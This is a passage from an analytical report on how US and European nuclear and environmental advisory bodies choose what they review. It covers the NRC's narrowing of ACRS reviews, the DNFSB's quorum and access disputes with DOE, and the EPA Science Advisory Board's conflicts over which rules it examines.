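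- thresholds, based on how often an event is likely to happen, for deciding which accidents a safety assessment must cover
- a way for applicants to propose risk-based alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria
- more freedom for plant owners to change analytical methods, and to use risk calculations to justify changes to a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee said in its letter on the package that it had followed the flow chart and focused on the novel aspects of those five. The five were sensible choices. Accident thresholds, for example, influence every later safety assessment. But the five did not include the package's changes to emergency preparedness requirements or its reconsideration of how long licence renewals should last.

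Questioning at the public meeting also helped clarify when the NRC might still oversee suppliers, which could matter to people living near a plant with a faulty valve. An earlier version of the quality assurance proposal would have removed the need for this oversight, but the staff had since softened it so that oversight could continue if the Commission directed. Walt Kirchner, a committee member, asked what would trigger it, and the staff said the triggers would include reports of defects and allegations.

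### Asking for leave

The committee or the NRC's staff can still propose a review that fails the first step of the chart, but the Commission must approve it before the committee can begin. The committee never had complete freedom to choose its subjects, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act already required a federal officer to approve each agenda. But that officer would have had to refuse a subject to block it, whereas the Commission can now block a review by not acting on the request.

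In 1974 William Stratton proposed nearly the opposite, that the committee should decide which of its compulsory reviews to skip. The Commission now decides which optional reviews the committee may add.

Asking permission is also difficult in practice, because a committee often starts with a suspicion and must do some work to find out whether it is right. It has to persuade the Commission that the subject deserves attention before doing much of that work. The committee could probably have gotten permission to pursue the pressure vessel question of the 1960s, because it had the failed heat exchanger as evidence. The consultant's 1969 question about failed shutdowns would have been harder to justify.

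The committee has more discretion over power uprates. The Commission kept "first-of-a-kind" uprates within the committee's scope, and in July 2025 the committee authorised a memorandum explaining to the NRC's reactor licensing office that it meant uprates using an analytical method or fuel design for the first time. The staff were to refer those applications to the committee, which would then decide, based on the details of each, whether to review it and write a report.

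The staff see every application, while the committee can judge whether an unfamiliar method is likely to cause trouble. The committee can also refuse an unpromising case, which spares it the kind of review that Halnon remembered. The weakness is that the process relies on the staff to refer cases. If they don't recognise that an old method is being stretched to a new use, the application never reaches the committee, which might have noticed.

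### The Kemmerer permit

TerraPower's Natrium reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, was an early test of the shorter reviews. Like Fermi-1, it uses liquid metal as a coolant. The NRC's staff planned to finish reviewing TerraPower's application for a construction permit by the end of 2025. According to ACRS, the committee compressed seven planned meetings into three to support that schedule.

The September meeting was to cover the process for deciding which systems matter most for safety, along with parts of the siting studies. In October members would examine the plant's structures and equipment and complete a draft list of novel issues. In November they would follow up on anything from the first two meetings, including changes that TerraPower or the staff had made in response. Five days were reserved for the three meetings, and the full committee would then discuss its letter in a separate session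 in November or December. By June 2026 Petti was listing Kemmerer among the committee's completed reviews.

The drop from seven meetings to three does not prove that the review was either efficient or hasty. To find as much in three meetings as it would have in seven, the committee would have to find about 2.3 times as much per meeting. That is quite possible if the old plan would have given whole days to chapters that nobody doubted, but much less likely if each of the seven meetings would have covered something difficult. Nobody ran the longer review of Kemmerer, so there are no findings from it to compare.

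The timing of the work changed as well as the amount. The committee used to review an application chapter by chapter, usually late, after the staff had finished their safety evaluation and resolved all its open items. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who has worked both for the NRC and in industry, said people saw this as "running the gauntlet", because the committee's time was added to everyone else's. The committee now begins as soon as the NRC accepts an application and works in parallel with the staff, so members can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it. If Kemmerer-style reviews turn out to be better, the early start might be the reason, and the committee could have started early without giving up any reviews.

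Petti told the Commission that many recent construction permit applications contain less detailed analysis than those for existing plants did, and that the missing work moves to the operating licence. He expected the operating licence review for a first-of-a-kind plant to be more intense and said it might need more resources to stay within the 18-month schedule. A short permit review may therefore be reasonable, or it may only postpone the more difficult review.

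Halnon told the commissioners he did not want to "gaslight" them with a downward trend in meetings and letters, because the end of several large reviews would have lowered the numbers anyway. Harrington said the committee had set no target for the number of meetings. Its construction permit review for the Clinch River reactor, which uses well-understood technology, took only one or two meetings.

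When Weaver asked how the committee measured success, Halnon said the first measure was whether it met the schedule. The committee had tried and abandoned other indicators, and he planned to have observers watch its meetings later in 2026 to see whether members were following the new methods. Meeting the schedule matters to applicants and is easy to measure, but a committee could do it while missing every serious error. A more useful test would be to review in depth a few matters that the chart had screened out and count the errors found.

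### The rule of November 2026 and the bill in Congress

The NRC eventually began changing its regulations to match the new practice. On 1 September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) still listed a rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions" as due at the end of that month. The agency published a rule on the committee in the Federal Register on 17 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

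The rule limits the committee to reviews that the NRC considers required by statute, and focuses it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Commission no longer has to refer licence renewals. The rule also drops the wording that allowed the Commission to refer amendments, although the Commission may still request a particular review or study. The committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research end.

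The 1981 procedure that gave the Commission 90 days to answer the committee's proposals for new regulations also disappears. The committee can still comment on standards that the NRC proposes, because section 29 requires it to. But the Commission no longer has to respond when the committee thinks the NRC should write a rule that nobody at the agency has proposed. Keeping that duty would have been a very small burden, since the Commission could always decline a recommendation and only had to give a public reason.

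| Matter | Before June 2025 | Since the June 2025 direction | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or licence for a new power reactor | Mandatory, by statute | Mandatory, with most depth for novel issues | Still mandatory |
| Licence renewal | Mandatory, by regulation | Only if the Commission directs | No duty to refer |
| Licence amendment | On referral | Only if the Commission directs | Only if the Commission asks |
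| NRC safety research | Regular review | Only if the Commission directs | Regular review ends |
| Subject the committee picks | Own initiative | Needs the Commission's approval | Only if the Commission asks |
| Committee's proposal for a new regulation | Reply due in 90 days | Provision still in the regulations | Provision removed |

The rule also excludes subjects that the NRC considers unrelated or only tangential to a plant's safety. Its examples include emergency response outside the site, physical security and exercises in which a mock force attacks a plant. Halnon had already described a similar boundary for emergencies. He said the committee would follow radioactive material from the reactor for as long as it was a hazard but did not need to examine evacuation plans, which are other agencies' responsibility. That division is workable, but excluding security is a bigger break with the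 past, because protection against sabotage was one of the general safety issues the committee was working on in 1974.

The rule's new minimum of seven members is a little more protective than the statute, which sets no minimum. The committee has had nine members over the past year, so the Commission could leave two seats empty and still comply. The NRC estimates that the whole rule will save $16.1 million before discounting, or less than $400,000 a year when annualised. That is a small sum for an agency that licenses nuclear power plants, so the case for the rule has to rest mainly on the time and attention it saves.

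The NRC used a direct final rule, which is meant for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose seriously. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. Comments will also count towards a companion proposed rule. The NRC was optimistic in calling the change non-controversial, since a well-known critic had objected to its main elements at the committee's own meeting in July 2025. The procedure is also not certain to succeed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the Sunset Rule, another direct final rule under the same order, as completed in January 2026 "with partial withdrawal".

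The House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, H.R. 9613, which would write the order's directive on the committee into law. The Senate has not yet acted on it. A forerunner, H.R. 4675, dates from 2023, before the order.

The order left the statutory duty of review in place and told the NRC to do no more than the statute required. The rule ends mandatory review of renewals, which only a regulation required, but keeps it for new power reactors because the NRC has no power to end it. Putting the directive into statute would make the narrower role last longer, because a future president could revoke the order and a future Commission could rewrite the rule, but neither could undo an Act of Congress.

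### The arguments for focus and for independence

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in a statement on the rule that the reform "focuses that expertise where it matters most", on novel, safety-significant issues. Halnon also supported the rule. The committee had been asking for fewer compulsory reviews since 1960 and had begun to narrow its reviews in 2020, well before the order, which is a reason not to discount his support just because the Commission appoints the committee's members. Halnon said the committee was already on a "glide path" and that the order made the change more urgent.

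Outside pressure had also been growing. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023), a Nuclear Innovation Alliance report, drew its evidence from interviews with more than 35 people, including current and former members of the committee, former commissioners and former NRC staff. Jeffrey Merrifield, who co-wrote the report, was himself a former commissioner. Such interviews are better at showing where a process irritates the people inside it than at showing which of the irritating reviews prevented accidents. The report proposed more engagement by the Commission and more effective committee staff, neither of which depended on ending own-initiative reviews.

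The number of new designs is a strong practical argument for narrowing the committee's reviews. In January 2026 the committee had lead members for 14 groups of reactor designs, from large light-water plants to microreactors. All nine members are part-time. If every design arrives with a full set of reports, time spent on routine renewals will leave less for new designs such as molten-salt reactors. But by June 2026 the committee was not yet short of time. Halnon told the Commission that the committee's schedule was flexible because it had a limited number of applications, and that it would have to work out what to do when the volume rose. The Commission could have kept some of the optional reviews until the volume rose.

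At the July 2025 meeting, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the "artificially imposed schedule" for designs that might raise difficult technical problems, and urged members to tell the Commission if they lacked time. The committee can answer that it has not capped its meetings and is willing to hold special sessions. But Petti, its vice-chairman, told the Commission that the NRC's staff might feel pressure to accept an application before it was ready, and the review schedule starts when they accept it. Starting early helps the committee only if the application it receives is reasonably complete.

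Lyman also opposed requiring the committee to separate out novel issues. The committee's reply, that it still looks at the whole safety case, is a good one for new reactors but does little for plants that are already running. Nobody would have considered the stuck valve or the misleading water level at Three Mile Island a novel technology. The committee failed to act on the engineer's warning even though it was free to choose its subjects at the time. A committee that received the same warning today would also have to persuade the Commission to let it investigate.

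His complaint about secrecy was more specific. He said the committee had discussed draft rules with the NRC's staff in public subcommittee meetings for 50 years and would now do so in private. The committee was indeed changing its procedures to allow closed sessions on rule language that the agency had not yet settled. An advantage of such sessions is that the staff can show a rough draft and change it without having to defend every word. The full committee also discussed the July 2026 package in public before the NRC published it, and set aside an hour and a half for comments. People outside the agency could therefore still respond, but they could not see what the committee had said in private about earlier drafts, or what the staff had changed as a result.

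The same thing is happening less formally with reactor applications. Members now sometimes settle a question with the staff in a one-hour telephone call instead of scheduling a subcommittee meeting, as they once would have, which saves everyone travel and preparation. Halnon said that much of the committee's value "doesn't make it to the letter" because it comes from discussions beforehand. That may be true, and these discussions may lead to better reactors, but they weaken one of the few powers an adviser has, because the Commission can disregard a concern raised on the telephone without anyone outside knowing.

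Lyman called the committee's review "the last bulwark" of independent reactor safety review in the United States. Halnon used "independent" in a more limited sense, telling the commissioners that the committee makes independent decisions within constraints set by the Atomic Energy Act, the executive order and the Commission's expectations. He also described the committee and the staff as "one team". An adviser who talks this way could become too comfortable with the staff whose work he reviews.

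So far members still disagree with the staff when they think it necessary. In July 2025 the committee told the staff that X-energy would find it hard to validate its method for estimating how much radioactive material its reactor could release, because the available models described a different fuel from the one the reactor would use. Petti later said that the company had "missed some big stuff". He also described an unnamed vendor that wanted to depart from accepted design standards in a new technology with no operating experience. The committee objected, and held to its view when the staff disagreed. Both cases concerned new technology, and they are good evidence that members speak frankly about the subjects they are allowed to review, but they can't show what members would have said about the subjects they can no longer review.

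Staff losses at the NRC strengthen the case for outside review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* described above-normal attrition at the agency and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that those who had left were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. Under the new method, the committee leaves the detailed check of familiar parts to the staff, and Halnon accepted that the committee might miss some of the smaller compliance problems. This division of labour is efficient when the staff are experienced, but if many of the experienced people have gone, the familiar parts may get less scrutiny from both the committee and the staff.

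Matthew Marzano, another commissioner, raised a version of this concern in June 2026. He praised the committee's reforms and said that its independent and transparent reviews were "more critical than ever". He then asked how the NRC would spot gaps in its technical knowledge when so many staff were leaving and the committee was moving away from some of the work that used to reveal them. Halnon answered that members ask probing questions during reviews and notice whether the staff can answer coherently. That should work for subjects that come up in a reactor application. The committee examined the NRC's methods directly in its 1991 letter on the agency's inconsistent use of risk assessment, but it would now need the NRC's permission to do so again.

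## Nuclear bodies elsewhere: self-chosen subjects and referral compared

The ACRS lost its freedom to choose subjects in 2025, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board") still has that freedom by statute. The Board advises the US Energy Secretary on safety at the sites that build and maintain nuclear weapons and clean up the waste. With about 110 staff, it is more of an agency than a committee, but the Secretary may reject its advice.

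By the summer of 2026 the Board had one member instead of five, and the Department of Energy (DOE) was withholding documents that the Board's staff had received for years. The Board's formal right to choose its subjects had not changed, so its case is a fairly direct test of how useful that right is when a board lacks members and information.

### What the statute gives the Board

Congress created the Board in 1988 because DOE both operates and regulates its weapons facilities, and because the urgency of maintaining a nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then led lawmakers to question whether DOE could keep its sites safe without outside oversight.

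The Board can start an investigation without a referral. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) requires it to investigate any event or practice at a defence nuclear facility "which the Board determines" has harmed, or may harm, public health and safety. It can also carry out special studies, station inspectors at the sites and follow up information from the public. The main limit is that its functions exclude the safety of atomic weapons themselves, although it is entitled to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

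The statute also requires one review from the Board, which must examine the design of every new defence nuclear facility before construction begins. Neither the Board's action nor its failure to act may delay the project, so DOE never has to wait for the review and loses nothing if it never happens.

The Board has much stronger rights to information than an ordinary advisory committee. The Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, personnel and information the Board considers necessary. As the Board reads the law, the Secretary may deny access only to an individual who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for his or her duties. The Board can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them. It cannot order DOE to fix a faulty valve, but it can impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, including a written explanation of what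 DOE is doing about the fault.

The Board sends the Secretary a draft of each formal recommendation at least 30 days before the final version, under the provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*. It then publishes the recommendation for public comment, and the Secretary must accept or reject it in writing. The Board also reports to Congress each year on its recommendations and any unresolved safety problems. The Secretary's duty to respond is broader than the NRC's old duty to the ACRS, because the Board can require a formal answer about a single building.

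The Board has used this freedom on subjects that DOE would probably not have referred to it. In its most recent recommendation, of January 2024, the Board said that Los Alamos National Laboratory was moving radioactive material around its site without analysing some accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. It also questioned the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, because the design relied on workers noticing a spill or fire with their own senses and getting out before they received any dose. GAO describes both cases.

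### Recommendation 2020-1, from finding to overdue order

For Recommendation 2020-1, the Board used the procedure to examine a broad subject of its own choosing, DOE's safety rules, rather than any one facility. It concluded that the department's regulations, directives and standards did not contain enough firm requirements to protect workers and the public consistently.

DOE responded with an implementation plan, as the statute requires. The plan's most important commitment was a new order on "safety basis" documents, which set out a facility's hazards and the controls that keep it safe. Experts from industry, DOE and the Board drafted the order together. So far the Board had succeeded, although it had no power to compel anything. It had chosen an unglamorous subject, obtained a written plan and helped to write the order.

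DOE was supposed to issue the order by 27 December 2024, along with a standard on how officials review and approve safety documents. A revised standard for sorting facilities by hazard was due in June 2025. In May 2025 DOE told the Board that it couldn't estimate a completion date for any of the three documents until it better understood the effects of changes within the department. DOE could have proposed a revised plan but had not by January 2026, when DNFSB (2026) reported the delay to Congress. DOE still had not issued the order in July 2026, more than 18 months after it was due.

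The Board had asked for firmer requirements, but DOE had meanwhile started to revise its nuclear safety rules for other reasons and was considering whether to drop some of the existing ones. The Board asked for a memorandum from the Secretary whose title referred to eliminating the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" from all the department's directives and regulations. It did not get the memorandum or the draft changes to the rule on workers' radiation protection.

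The Board can be no worse off when DOE rejects a recommendation than when DOE accepts one but doesn't carry it out. DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where an earthquake followed by a fire could expose nearby workers to large doses. In 2023 the Board used its other power and required an annual report and briefing on the safety upgrades there. DOE therefore still had to report on the subject after the rejection, although it missed the instalment due in April 2026.

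### Order 140.1 and the reply from Congress

The Board's access had been in dispute before. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which replaced an older order on how its staff and contractors should deal with the Board. Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette tried but failed to reassure the members at a public hearing that August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018). All four members, from both parties, opposed the order.

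In a letter to the Secretary that September, DNFSB (2018) made four objections:

- The order exempted lower-hazard nuclear facilities, and any facility or activity that could not harm public health and safety. DOE would decide which ones those were.
- It defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers inside.
- It omitted the words "as the Board considers necessary" from the Board's right of access.
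- It let DOE refuse documents and meetings that were part of a decision still in progress.

Together, these provisions would have given DOE considerable control over the Board's agenda, even though none of them specified what the Board should study. Under the first, for example, DOE could have put a building out of the Board's reach by classifying it as low-hazard. The order made a real concession by promising the Board the information behind such a classification on request, but the Board would first have had to suspect the right building.

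DOE was reasonably concerned about sharing unfinished decisions, since officials may write less candidly if an outside body reads every draft. But the Board had good reason to see drafts, particularly for new buildings, while changes were still cheap.

Congress sided largely with the Board in the defence authorisation act of December 2019. It limited the Secretary's power to deny access and, to preserve candour, barred the Board from publishing legally protected deliberative information. The Board could therefore read a draft but not release it. This was a sensible compromise between access and candour, and other committees could copy it.

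GAO later found that DOE had inappropriately tried to make itself responsible for deciding what access the Board should have, as DNFSB (2026) recalled in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. DOE replaced the order with a revised one, 140.1A, and in 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on access. In July 2025 the Board reported no denials for the previous six months, so the response from Congress had worked for a few years at least.

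### The Board falls to one member

A body that chooses its own subjects also needs members who can agree on them. In 2018, the year of Order 140.1, two outside assessments found that divisive relations among the Board's members were a main cause of its poor performance and low morale. The Board has since started to include members' priorities early in its annual work planning and has written a policy on how members may redirect staff to new work during the year. Without such procedures, five experts who are free to choose subjects can give the same engineers competing assignments.

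Since then, a shortage of members has become the bigger problem. The President nominates all five members and the Senate confirms them. Three make a quorum. If vacancies leave the Board without a quorum, the chairperson may still make recommendations and open investigations for up to a year, but only after notifying Congress and with another member's agreement. The Board lost its quorum in October 2023, and its Los Alamos recommendation three months later appears to have relied on this exception.

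The Board lost its quorum again in February 2025 when Joyce Connery retired, leaving Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025), Summers finished his second term on 18 October, leaving Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member. Lee could not use the exception because there was no other member to agree with her, and it expired after a year anyway. The Board can't make another formal recommendation until it has new members.

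The 2019 act that protected the Board's access contributed to this. Members could previously stay until a successor took office, but the act let them stay past their terms only if their departure would leave the Board without a quorum. The Board already lacked a quorum in October 2025, so Summers had to leave. Under the old rule he could have stayed, and the two members could have kept making recommendations for about four more months. The same rule will apply to Lee in 2027, and if the Board still has no quorum then, it could have no members.

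The statute requires the President to nominate a successor within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but this doesn't guarantee that the seat is filled. A campaign text reposted by nuclear-news as *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB)* (2026) said that Lee was still the only member in August 2026, and blamed recent administrations of both parties for the vacancies.

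Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to impose reporting requirements on DOE. The technical staff kept working and could still examine subjects that nobody had referred to them. However, some DOE officials said the department had not answered certain requests because the Board had no quorum. The Board replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. The Board seems to be right, since the access provision has no such condition, but a lone member has less standing to insist on this than five would.

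### The access dispute of 2026

The second dispute over access began in 2025, when the Board's staff wanted to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada used for plutonium experiments. Leaders of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, were considering exempting the laboratory from requirements for fire suppression and safe evacuation. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption could not be justified technically. The Board's staff tried for five months to arrange a discussion, and during that time NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The Board had chosen an important subject early enough to affect the decision, but DOE blocked the review by not replying.

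On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent the managers of its sites a memorandum on dealing with the Board. They told staff not to share draft standards or deliberative information, and to refer upwards any request that might fall outside the Board's authority. One of the two, Greg Sosson, said in a presentation the following month, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), that Congress had created the Board in response to growing concerns about how well DOE was protecting the public and its workers.

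Part of DOE's case is sound. The Board's jurisdiction has limits, not every building at a weapons site is a defence nuclear facility, and somebody has to be able to object when an adviser exceeds its remit. Field offices had complained that the Board was doing so. But the memorandum repeated DOE's 2018 position on draft standards, which Congress had rejected. It also cited the exclusion for atomic weapons without mentioning the next sentence of the statute, which entitles the Board to weapons information that it needs for its other functions.

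In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) called the access problems the most significant in its history. DOE had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. The Board listed 17 other items that it considered denied in effect because DOE had not answered or delivered, although a few of them were already moot.

One of the 17 was a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. A fault in a tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA had met the Board's staff twice about the testers, but on 11 March it paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not announced a conclusion by July. The Board's jurisdiction is less clear here than in the case of the laboratory fire, because the testers also check parts of the weapons. Even so, an open-ended pause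 has the same effect as a refusal, and DOE can impose one without showing that the Board lacks jurisdiction.

Most of the explicit denials concerned more routine information. NNSA stopped inviting the Board's staff to a regular call about safety and operations across its sites. It withdrew weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and it removed from reports on the Nevada site information it considered unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. It also refused to provide the schedule of upcoming plutonium experiments at that site.

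These losses may harm a body that chooses its own subjects more than the loss of a particular file would. The Board can complain to Congress about the testers because it knows they exist. Its staff learn what to ask about from calls, schedules and weekly reports, and they can't name subjects they would have found in a report they never received. A committee that works only on referral would be affected much less, because others choose its subjects.

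| Power | What the statute provides | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subjects | The Board decides | Staff can still start reviews, but the Board can't open a formal investigation |
| Recommendations | Quorum of three, or two members for up to a year | None possible with one member |
| Access | Whatever the Board considers necessary | Eight explicit denials in six months |
| Reporting requirements | Binding on the Secretary | DOE had answered three and missed others |
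| Publication | Recommendations and reports to Congress | Reports continue |

The Board's freedom to choose its subjects still had some value. In October 2025, the month it fell to one member, the Board sent DOE the results of an investigation at Pantex. The investigation had started with workers' allegations about quality checks on safety components, and the Board did not need a referral from DOE to pursue it. It found 19 opportunities for improvement. DOE missed the April 2026 deadline to respond, but the findings were public.

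The Board could also publicise its own difficulties. *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that in September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature unanimously approved letters calling for federal intervention. Publicity had not settled the dispute by late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

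Freedom to choose subjects has some value even without access and members. In 2026 the Board still had roughly the power of a well-informed critic, though that is much less than Congress intended. DOE never challenged the Board's general right to choose its subjects, but it argued about jurisdiction or left letters unanswered, while successive presidents left seats empty.

### Referral in France, Germany and Switzerland

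European governments have relied more on referral. In France, the nuclear regulator convenes standing groups of experts to advise it on the files it refers to them. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission advises the federal environment ministry, which asked it in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to review the safety of the country's nuclear power plants. The commission reported that May, in less time than the Board's staff spent trying to arrange one discussion about fire protection. A ministry that has publicly asked a question and needs the answer has good reason to help its advisers get the data.

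Under the Nuclear Energy Act, Switzerland's Federal Nuclear Safety Commission prepares opinions that the government requests, but it also examines fundamental questions of nuclear safety and may comment on the expert reports of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate. This right to comment is narrower than the American Board's right to investigate, and it leaves the commission partly dependent on what the inspectorate chose to examine. But it is harder to obstruct, because the commission can start from a finished document.

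## The Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board: a dispute over who picks the rules to be reviewed

The Science Advisory Board (SAB) advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Like the Swiss commission, it may comment on work a regulator has already drafted, and it can examine the science behind any rule the agency proposes without waiting for a referral. The SAB usually has around 40 members, most of them academics, and they can't review every rule. Since 2018 its members and successive heads of EPA have disagreed about who should choose which rules it reviews.

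### What EPA must show the SAB

The SAB's role comes from a research authorisation act for 1978, passed in November 1977. The current text is in the U.S. Code section *Science Advisory Board*. When EPA sends a proposed regulation, standard, limitation or criteria document (a summary of the evidence on a pollutant's effects) to another federal agency for formal review, it must also "make available" the proposal to the SAB at that time, along with the relevant scientific and technical information it holds.

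The SAB "may" then advise EPA's head, the Administrator, on whether the scientific and technical basis of the proposal is adequate. Any advice must come "within the time specified by the Administrator", and the law sets no minimum period. The SAB is therefore entitled to the papers and free to choose among them, but EPA doesn't have to wait for its advice or respond to it.

The SAB must also give advice when the Administrator requests it, and since 1980 certain committees of Congress have been able to request it too. The statute once required the SAB to review EPA's five-year research plan, but Congress removed that requirement in 1995.

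### From a list of planned rules to a vote

Before 2020, screening began with the regulatory agenda, a list of planned rules that EPA publishes twice a year. A work group of SAB members went through the list and EPA's information on the supporting science, according to EPA's *Notification of a Public Meeting of the Chartered Science Advisory Board* (2018). The work group questioned EPA staff when necessary, then recommended which rules to review. The full SAB discussed the recommendations in public and voted.

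Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Cutting Science Advisors Out of the Decision Making Process* lists some of the factors behind these choices, including the importance of the science to EPA's mission, the novelty of the method and the environmental stakes. Unlike the ACRS's screening chart, this process did not exclude any proposed rule in advance. But it depended on EPA describing its plans properly and early. In April 2018 EPA proposed to restrict the kinds of studies it could use in writing rules, and members said the decision had blindsided them.

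A vote did not always start a review either. When the SAB voted in May 2018 to examine several major rules, it asked the Administrator to let it go ahead. The statute does not require his permission for advice on a proposed rule, but the SAB can set up a new investigative panel only if he agrees that it is necessary, and the SAB's staff are EPA employees. The SAB could write a letter by itself, but a long technical review was difficult without the agency's help.

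### What the SAB reviewed between 2017 and 2020

In May 2018, the board voted to review EPA's most important reversals of climate policy. According to Inside Climate News' *In Rebuke to Pruitt, EPA Science Board Votes to Review Climate Policy*, these included the repeal of the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations, and weaker standards for cars. Only two members dissented, although Scott Pruitt, the EPA Administrator, had appointed about 15 of the 44.

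The work group's usual complaint was that EPA had offered too little evidence to judge its proposals. One proposal would have removed limits on glider trucks, which combine a new body with an old engine. Inside Climate News' *Pruitt's Anti-Climate Agenda Is Facing New Challenge From Science Advisers* quotes the work group as finding that EPA could have tested its claims about the trucks' emissions, safety and cost but seemed not to have tried. More than a thousand pages of technical assessments and other studies had supported the Obama administration's standards for cars. BloombergQuint's *EPA's Own Science Advisers to Rebuke Agency Over Auto Rollback* (2018) reported that the work group thought the evidence for reopening those standards was much thinner.

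The SAB also asked to review what EPA called a transparency rule, a proposal that would have stopped the agency from basing major regulations on research whose underlying data were not public. Much research on air pollution relies on private medical records, so the rule could have excluded some of the evidence behind existing limits. In a letter of 28 June 2018, the SAB objected that EPA seemed to have designed the rule without a public process for consulting scientists (Malakoff, 2018, *EPA Science Advisers Want Chance To Comment On Transparency Plan*).

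EPA replied on 19 April 2019, according to Christopher Frey (2019), an engineer who later became an EPA official. By then Andrew Wheeler had replaced Pruitt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Times EPA Administrator Wheeler Failed His Science Advisors This Week* says Wheeler asked only how the agency should handle access to confidential business information and personal data. If the SAB had kept to that question, it would have helped EPA carry out the rule without considering whether the rule made sense.

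The Science Advisory Board's draft report said the rule "may not add transparency" and might make some research more difficult. The board found important terms such as "raw data" unclear. It suggested applying the rule only to information produced after it took effect, since 25-year-old data might be on floppy disks or lost.

This was one of four draft reviews that EPA released at the end of 2019. *Advisory panel slams Trump's regulatory rollbacks* (Reilly, Brugger and colleagues, 2020) described the other three, on cars, mercury from power plants, and which waters the Clean Water Act protects. None of the four covered the Clean Power Plan or glider trucks. By this time Pruitt and Wheeler had appointed most of the SAB's members, so the criticisms are hard to dismiss as the work of the previous administration's scientists.

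EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, its partner on the car standards rule, had argued that weaker standards would make new cars cheaper, so people would scrap old ones. Their model predicted so much scrapping that the total number of cars on the road would fall. In its review, the SAB found this prediction implausible and traced it to faulty equations for sales and scrappage. It said that with these flaws corrected, the existing standards "might provide a better outcome for society". On mercury, the SAB wanted a new risk assessment because EPA's had not followed the SAB's earlier recommendations on method or used more recent health research.

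The SAB voted in June 2019 to write a commentary on the waters rule. The proposed rule excluded many wetlands without a direct surface connection to protected waters. The SAB had already reviewed the evidence that water and pollution can travel underground between such wetlands and protected waters, and EPA offered no new science to the contrary. The final version, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Commentary on the Proposed Rule Defining the Scope of Waters Federally Regulated* (2020), concluded that the rule lacked a scientific justification. Four members did not concur, including one who had sat on the work group that drafted the commentary.

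EPA and the Army finalised the waters rule on 23 January 2020, and the SAB approved its commentary the next day, too late to affect the rule. But EPA had seen a draft by December 2019, so it could have used the advice.

The proposed car rule could have frozen fuel standards at 37 miles per gallon for model years 2020 to 2026, according to Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Presents Testimony on Rollback of Clean Car Standards* (2020), but the final rule of March 2020 required improvements of 1.5% a year. This change moved the rule toward the SAB's analysis, though nothing shows that the SAB caused it. EPA's inspector general later found that the two agencies' technical staff had not collaborated on the final version. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Concerns About the Process Used for the SAFE Vehicles Rule* (2021) concluded that EPA's actions had undercut the rule's quality, which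 would be surprising if EPA had taken the scientific criticism seriously.

EPA also went ahead with the transparency rule. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Recommended Actions to Restore Trust in Science* (2022) recounts that a court overturned the rule on 1 February 2021 because the agency had relied on the wrong legal authority, so the SAB's scientific objections did not decide the outcome.

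### The memorandum of February 2020

In June 2019 Wheeler told the SAB that its way of working with EPA was "broken", and later that year EPA circulated a draft replacement. The draft gave the chair three business days to decide, "in consultation with EPA", whether a proposal had scientific aspects that merited review, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Motivation, Legality of Memo to EPA Science Advisory Board Questioned* (2020).

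About a third of the members sent comments, which Reilly obtained through a freedom of information request (*Science Advisory Board revamp faced internal pushback*, 2020). Rob Merritt, a retired oil company geologist, wrote that the plan could "strip the SAB of any realistic oversight". Alison Cullen, a professor of public policy, accepted that the existing process had problems but doubted that the new one complied with the SAB's statute.

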